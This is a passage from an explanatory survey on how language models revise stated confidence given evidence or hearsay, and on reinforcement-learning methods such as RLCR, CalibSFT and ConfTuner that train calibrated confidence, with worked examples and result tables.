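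### Everyday evidence and hearsay

*Hearsay or Fact?* studies how models' confidence changes after a single everyday sentence. Each item has a picture caption, a hypothesis about the scene and two further sentences, one written to make the hypothesis more likely and the other to make it less likely. The main experiment tests 15 configurations, each a model run in a particular way, on 120 or 240 items each.

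The main measure, directional movement, is half the difference between the probabilities given after the strengthening sentence and after the weakening one. GPT-6.1 Sol's probability rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points after strengthening sentences and fell by 24.7 after weakening ones, so its directional movement was 25.3 points. On average, every configuration's probability moved in the intended direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 points.

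Individual updates were less reliable, with 5% to 25% going the wrong way depending on the configuration. Some of these are probably noise, since Qwen3-8B's answers differed by an average of 9.6 points when the researcher gave it the same prompt twice. Others may reflect problems in the materials, since people who checked the original dataset judged about 9% of the sentences labeled as weakening to be strengthening.

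In one part of the experiment, the words "Here is something else you learned" became "Someone said that". A sensible reader should usually give hearsay less weight, as the baker's case shows. Suppose the yeast stays flat 80% of the time if it is dead and 20% of the time if it is alive. An assistant reports that it stayed flat, and would say so 90% of the time if this were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The probability of hearing the report is then

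- 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 if the yeast is dead, and
- 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 if it is alive.

The ratio is 1.86, so the report has a weight of 2.7 decibans instead of 6 and takes the baker from 50% to 65%.

Hearsay reduced how much the models' confidence moved in 14 of the 15 configurations. The reduction was statistically reliable in 13 of them, where it ranged from 2.0 to 8.9 points. In all seven configurations with a published comparison, hearsay also caused more updates in the wrong direction, so the models were not simply discounting the information. For OLMo-2, a small open model, the rate of such updates rose from 16% to 22%.

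In one example, the caption described college football players, and the weakening evidence was that the players were all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability for the hypothesis from 80% to 0% when this was presented as a fact, but raised it to 100% when it was presented as something someone had said, perhaps because the model treated the claim as absurd. Rejecting the claim could justify leaving the probability at 80%, but it is harder to see why it would justify raising it to 100%.

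### Extreme answers and several estimates

Extreme answers make updates hard to measure. If a model's confidence is already 100%, it cannot rise after strengthening evidence. Its log-odds are also infinite, so Igoe and colleagues treat 100% as 99.9%. *Hearsay or Fact?* therefore compares asking for one probability with asking for five probabilities and their weights, then taking the weighted average. The table shows the share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95%, and the directional movement after sentences presented as fact.

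| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

Using five estimates reduced extreme answers in every configuration. In the two small models, it also made the probability respond much less to evidence. Updates that had left the probability unchanged now moved it, but often in the wrong direction. In the more capable models, the probability moved as much as before or only slightly less.

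In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the largest weight moved more than the weighted average, which moved more than the plain average. The weights therefore seem to contain some information about which estimates respond to the evidence. But a format that produces fewer extreme answers does not necessarily make the model update better.

*Hearsay or Fact?* cannot show which format is better, because its dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability. Nobody has established whether the right movement is 10 points or 30. The evidence needed to move a probability by a given number of points also depends on where it starts. A 20-point rise takes 3.7 decibans from 50% but 14.2 from 79%. EDB-Bio can test the size of updates because it has outcomes. Another approach, which *Hearsay or Fact?* attributes to a 2025 project called EvolveCast, is to compare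 a model's revisions after a news story with those of human forecasters. This comparison is useful only to the extent that the forecasters update well.

### Different kinds of evidence

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o against three assumptions from Bayesian theories of belief: supporting evidence should raise confidence in a hypothesis, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. Both models are obsolete, but the design illustrates a difficulty that also affects newer tests. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 school science questions.

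| Evidence supplied | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Passage with false statements in place of the true ones | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Correct passage plus false versions of half its sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Passage about a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Confidence rose with a correct passage and fell with a false one, as the assumptions require. But an irrelevant passage lowered it from 92.5% to 86.1%, slightly more than a false one did. That is a drop of about 3 decibans for evidence that should have had no weight. The models also stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a more credible source or a controlled experiment, though their accuracy did not always improve.

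These averages measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave, which could change with the passage, so they don't strictly test the assumptions. If a passage falsely claims that animal cells get their energy from chloroplasts, a model might switch its answer from "mitochondria" to "chloroplasts" and be quite confident in the new answer. Its confidence in "mitochondria" would still have fallen, as it should after opposing evidence. This might explain why evidence with false statements raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average confidence on mathematics problems from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. EDB-Bio and *Hearsay or Fact?* avoid this problem by keeping the hypothesis the same before and after the evidence.

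### What coherence tests can show without the truth

Coherence tests, which don't require known outcomes, can also check how confidence changes with evidence. If the baker's model assigns a 50% probability to dead yeast, and predicts that dead yeast stays flat 80% of the time and live yeast stays flat 20% of the time, it must raise dead yeast to 80% when told that the yeast stayed flat. Its current confidence must also equal the average of its possible confidences after the test, weighted by their predicted probabilities. A model at 50% that predicts it will move to either 80% or 40%, with equal probability, is incoherent because those average to 60%.

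The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, introduced by Imran and colleagues in 2025, measures whether a model's prior, likelihoods and updated probabilities are consistent with Bayes' theorem. *Hearsay or Fact?* reports that the coefficient had a strong positive correlation with model size in five families of base models.

Igoe and colleagues ran two further checks. For the order check, they placed one strong piece of evidence at different positions among nine uninformative ones and measured how much higher the model's confidence was when the strong item came first. For the conflict check, they gave the model a supporting result, a mirror-image opposing result, and both together. If the supporting result alone adds 5 decibans and the opposing one subtracts 3, together they should add 2. The table gives the order effect and the departure from this sum in decibans, both ideally zero, and repeats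 the Brier scores.

| Model | Order effect | Departure from the sum | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.288 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3, immediate | +0.69 | 7.54 | 0.334 |
| Ibis0, immediate | +0.18 | 0.94 | 0.193 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 | 0.207 |
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 | 0.177 |

GPT-5.6-Sol was the most coherent model on both checks, yet its probabilities were less accurate than always answering 50%. The classifier was the most accurate model but had the largest order effect. An order effect of 1 deciban is not trivial, since it can move a probability from 50% to 56%.

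The order check is the stricter of the two. The researchers chose the order, so it contained no information about the hypothesis and should not have affected the answer. By contrast, the weights of two results have to add up only if the results are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. Someone who reads two opposite reports of what looks like the same experiment may reasonably trust both less, so some of the departures from the sum could be sensible.

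A failed coherence check reveals an error even when nobody knows the answer. If a model gives 60% after seeing the evidence in one order and 70% after seeing it in another, at least one of these probabilities is wrong for that evidence. But passing every check doesn't show that a model is right. Suppose a second model wrongly assigns live yeast an 80% chance of failing the foam test and dead yeast only a 20% chance. Starting from a 50% probability that the yeast is dead, it correctly applies Bayes' theorem to the failed test and arrives at 20%. It is as coherent as the model that gives 80%, but it ranks live yeast as more likely. To find out which model to trust, the baker needs cases in which baking a new loaf with fresh yeast has shown whether the old yeast was to blame.

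## Training models to give calibrated confidences

A homeowner asks a model what caused a damp patch on a bedroom ceiling, and the model suggests a leaking roof, a leaking pipe or condensation. Developers can train a model on such questions with reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of the model's many attempts a numerical reward and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. The reward could measure the explanation's quality, such as its simplicity and coherence. It could also measure how well the model's confidence matches what a plumber or roofer later finds.

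### Rewards for explanatory virtues

Salimi and colleagues argue for rewarding explanatory virtues. Most training for explanatory tasks teaches a model to imitate reference explanations, but they argue that a text's probability is only a weak guide to whether it accounts for the observations, distinguishes between rival hypotheses and remains useful in other cases. Rewarding an exact match with a reference is also too rigid, because several hypotheses may be valid. They propose starting with automated checks, such as whether the hypothesis implies the observation, then adding rewards for explanations that are coherent, parsimonious, diverse and able to predict unseen cases. Rewards for individual reasoning steps could help the model identify where an explanation went wrong.

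The few existing examples mostly concern knowledge graphs, which are networks of recorded facts. One method, RLF-KG, rewards a hypothesis for how closely the facts it implies overlap with the observed ones. If a hypothesis implies four facts and three of them are among the four observed, there are five distinct facts in total and three are shared, so the overlap is 0.6. Salimi and colleagues consider such rewards practical but too narrow, because the rewards mainly measure whether a hypothesis reconstructs the observations.

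Even the broader rewards would not measure the model's confidence. A leaking roof and a leaking pipe can both explain the damp patch simply and coherently. A model that names the roof would get the same reward whether it was 55% or 99% confident, and whether or not the roof was leaking. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that training rarely targets a model's uncertainty over hypotheses, but none of the rewards they propose measures it. These rewards might still help a model think of better hypotheses.

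### Why rewarding correct answers doesn't produce honest doubt

Suppose instead that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct and the model states a confidence of *q*, the expected reward is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

The result doesn't depend on the stated confidence *q*, so a model that is right 60% of the time earns as much by stating 99% as by stating 60%. Declining to answer earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than declining.

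This reward also pushes the model to give its most likely answer every time. For a model that chooses among options, *SanSi* (2026) removes this pressure by subtracting from the reward the probability the model gave its chosen option. If the model chooses the roof with a probability of 60%, it gets 0.4 when it is right and −0.6 when it is wrong. These rewards average to zero if the roof is to blame 60% of the time, so training does not, on average, push the probability up or down. On average, the resulting updates reduce the Brier score. In three training runs, the calibration error was 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for ordinary supervised training, and accuracy was similar.

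### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Most users see a stated confidence rather than the probabilities behind an answer. Damani and colleagues train the stated confidence with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows the reward when the model blames the roof and has a 60% chance of being right.

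| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true probability *p* that its answer is correct, which gives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Choosing a cause with a 30% chance of being right would give an expected reward of at most 0.09.

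The Brier penalty alone lacks this second property, because a model could get a perfect score by naming an impossible cause with 0% confidence. The logarithmic score lacks it even when combined with the reward for correctness. At a true probability of 60%, the expected reward would be 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the model would do better by naming the impossible cause, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues show that a suitably weighted version of their result holds for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties.

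They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing paragraphs needed to answer two thirds of them. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets. The separate classifier in the table is a second language model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were correct.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
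|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but an ECE of 0.21 on other datasets is still high. In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier had the same ECE but a higher AUROC (0.78, against 0.67 for RLCR).

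In RLCR, the model also analyses its uncertainty in writing, but most of the gain in calibration came from the reward. Adding the written analysis to the model trained only for correctness reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

Training on one answer at a time also made confidence in rival answers more coherent. When the researchers sampled several answers to a HotpotQA question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer, the totals were close to 1. On other datasets the totals often exceeded 1, but by less than they did after training for correctness alone.

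Developers could add a bonus for explanatory virtues to this reward. As long as the bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, the model still does best by stating the true probability. However, the bonus can change which hypothesis the model names. Suppose the roof has a 70% chance of being the cause and its explanation earns a bonus of 0.2, while condensation has a 30% chance and earns 0.9. The total is then 0.49 + 0.2 = 0.69 for naming the roof and 0.09 + 0.9 = 0.99 for naming condensation. The model would do best to name condensation with 30% confidence, which is calibrated but omits the more likely cause.

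### Training on several hypotheses at once

Puri and colleagues extended RLCR to lists. The model gives *K* different answers with a confidence in each, and the reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty:

Σ *y*ᵢ − (1/*K*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

If the model gives the roof 50%, the pipe 30% and condensation 10%, and the pipe is leaking, the reward is 1 − (0.25 + 0.49 + 0.01)/3 = 0.75. If the cause is none of these, the reward is 0 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3 = −0.12. The reward therefore depends on the confidence in every listed hypothesis.

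The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on the diagnostic dataset DDXPlus, on HotpotQA questions with some of the necessary information removed, and on MBPP, a set of programming tasks that can each be solved by many different programs. The table gives the ECE of the first answer.

| Dataset | One answer, correctness only | One answer, RLCR | Three answers, correctness only | Three answers, RLCR |
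|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| MBPP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

Adding the calibration reward lowered the three-answer models' error for the set as a whole from 0.13 to 0.02 on DDXPlus and from 0.44 to 0.26 on MBPP, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 on HotpotQA.

On DDXPlus, the multi-answer model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 from three samples of the single-answer RLCR model, and used 63% fewer tokens. But the accuracy of its first diagnosis was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.55. The reward may contribute to this, because it is the same wherever a correct diagnosis appears in the list, so training doesn't encourage the model to put the most likely one first. A doctor who plans to test for all three diagnoses might accept this trade-off, but one who will act on the first should not. On MBPP, the average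 number of correct programs rose from 0.89 to 1.38, and the accuracy of the first program also rose, from 0.27 to 0.48.

The model did poorly on HotpotQA because it tended to make its three confidences sum to 1, as described earlier. In principle, it could have tried lower totals during training and received higher rewards for them, but Puri and colleagues report that it did not.

### Confidence values the model rarely tries

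*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure in models that give a single answer. Before any calibration training, three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, including those they got wrong. The researchers call the distribution of confidences a model states before this training its confidence prior.

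Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that the model tries. If the model states value *i* with probability πᵢ, the push towards that value is

πᵢ × (*u*ᵢ − *J*),

where *u*ᵢ is the expected reward for stating it and *J* is the average over all the values the model might state. Suppose the model's diagnosis of the ceiling has a 60% chance of being right, but the model states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 60% in the other. Stating 60% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24, against 0.36 for 95%, yet the push towards it is only 0.0012. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.031, about 25 times as strong.

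When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise during training. The model kept using a few confidence values and seemed mainly to shift probability among them. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. On the full set of mathematics benchmarks, however, the trained model had a higher AUROC than the original model (0.82 against 0.72), so the narrow range of confidence values limits discrimination but does not prevent all improvement.

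Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's score (100% if correct, 0% if incorrect). If the model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, the target is 65% for a correct response and 15% for an incorrect one. These targets still average 30% across all attempts (0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 15%). The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, and the model learns confidence from all of them but reasoning only from the correct ones.

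| Training | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | General reasoning: ECE | General reasoning: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The three most common confidence values made up 66% of the RLCR model's replies on general reasoning, but only 10% after CalibSFT. Average calibration and discrimination also improved for the other four reinforcement learning methods tested. CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on general reasoning from 0.657 to 0.612. Sampling the responses took 147 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for RLCR, but developers can reuse the responses for other training methods.

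### ConfTuner

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, describe a method that doesn't need to sample different confidence values. After the model answers, ConfTuner reads the probability *r*ᵢ that the model would write each number *i* from 0 to 100, then computes the average Brier penalty:

Σ *r*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)².

If the model would write "90%" with probability 0.7 and "60%" with probability 0.3, and the answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.675. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty. Li and colleagues proved that the penalty is lowest on average when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

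The ConfTuner paper trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. On StrategyQA, whose questions have unstated reasoning steps, averaging three prompted estimates worked better for Qwen, with an ECE of 0.123 against 0.182 for ConfTuner. The training carried over to another format. When models trained on percentages had to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead, they also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods did.

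ConfTuner's penalty is an average over the confidence values the model might write, so the formula for the push towards each value still applies. ConfTuner computes this average exactly, so training doesn't depend on a rare value appearing in a sample, but a value with a tiny probability still gets only a tiny push.

### A new ranking or a better report

Suppose the model gave its diagnosis of a leaking roof 95% before training and 60% after. Training may have changed how the model weighs the roof against the pipe, or only taught it to write a smaller number. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, draws a related distinction between an information gap, where the model hasn't gathered all the available evidence, and a reporting gap, where its stated probability differs from the best one given the evidence it has.

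Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, found evidence that training mainly changes how the model reports its confidence. Their reward was 2*q* − *q*² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence, which is equivalent to RLCR's reward. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed (from 34.5% to 35.8%). Training changed the model's token probabilities mostly at the digit that expresses confidence and left the reasoning tokens largely unaffected. The overall geometry of the model's internal representations at that digit also stayed nearly the same. They conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had. However, a comparison of overall geometry could miss a small but important change. The model also gave only one answer per question, so the experiment can't show whether training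 reordered rival hypotheses.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that much of the error is in how models report their confidence. Its method reads the model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steers the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, probes were much better calibrated than the stated confidence of a model already trained to forecast with reinforcement learning. But the probes were trained on labelled outcomes, which may explain part of their advantage.

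RLCR can even widen the gap between the confidence a model states and the confidence its samples imply. Like a reward for correctness alone, it favours naming the most likely cause every time, so a perfectly trained model would state 60% confidence in the roof but name it in every sample. Other rewards train a model's stated confidence to match its behaviour. *Position* (2026) proposes asking a model how likely it is to answer correctly, then scoring its reply against its accuracy over repeated attempts. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) mentions a reinforcement learning method that trains for faithful calibration.

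Training can also change actions without improving beliefs. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks such as finding an object under one of several cups. Before each action, the model listed the answers it still considered possible. The training program used the rules of each task to calculate the exact probability of every answer from the evidence so far. When two cups remained possible, the reward was about 0 for lifting another cup and about −7 for naming one, even if the guess was right.

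Sin and colleagues looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model's own list still contained several answers. Before training, the models answered anyway on 3% to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and task. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2%. Training did not consistently make the lists more accurate. When the researchers compared answers given with the same amount of evidence, they found that the trained models did better mainly because they waited for enough evidence. By contrast, training gave Ibis0 calibrated probabilities but no advantage in choosing experiments.

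To find out what training changed, an evaluator could give the old and new models the same fixed lists of hypotheses and compare several measurements.

| Measurement before and after training | Expected if only the report changed | Expected if the ranking changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of each listed hypothesis | Same order on a different scale | Different order in some sets |
| Samples and label probabilities, with no request for a confidence | Little change | Shift towards the newly favoured hypotheses |
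| Choice between bets, or of the first cause to check | Little change | Follows the new order |
| AUROC and pairwise accuracy on new cases | Little change within a set | Changes, and rises if the new order is better |
| Effect of altering an internal confidence signal | Changes the stated number but not the choice of hypothesis | Changes both |

The evaluator should also recalibrate the old model's confidences on labelled cases. If the recalibrated confidences match the new model's in both Brier score and order, training did no more than a simple adjustment could. The samples, bets and choices must come from conversations that don't mention confidence, because otherwise a model might choose whatever agrees with the confidence it has just stated.

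Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT also improved confidence estimates based on token probabilities and on repeated samples. Neither estimate is independent of the confidence the model states. The first uses the probabilities of the digits in the stated confidence, and the second averages the stated confidences of matching answers, so both could improve even if training changed only the confidence the model states.

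*CALIBER* (2026) points out that RLCR elicits confidence only after the answer, while CoCA elicits it only before, so the stated confidence can't reflect the model's reasoning. Eliciting confidence at both points would show whether reasoning about the ceiling shifts the model's confidence from the roof to the pipe, or whether its preference for the roof was fixed from the start.
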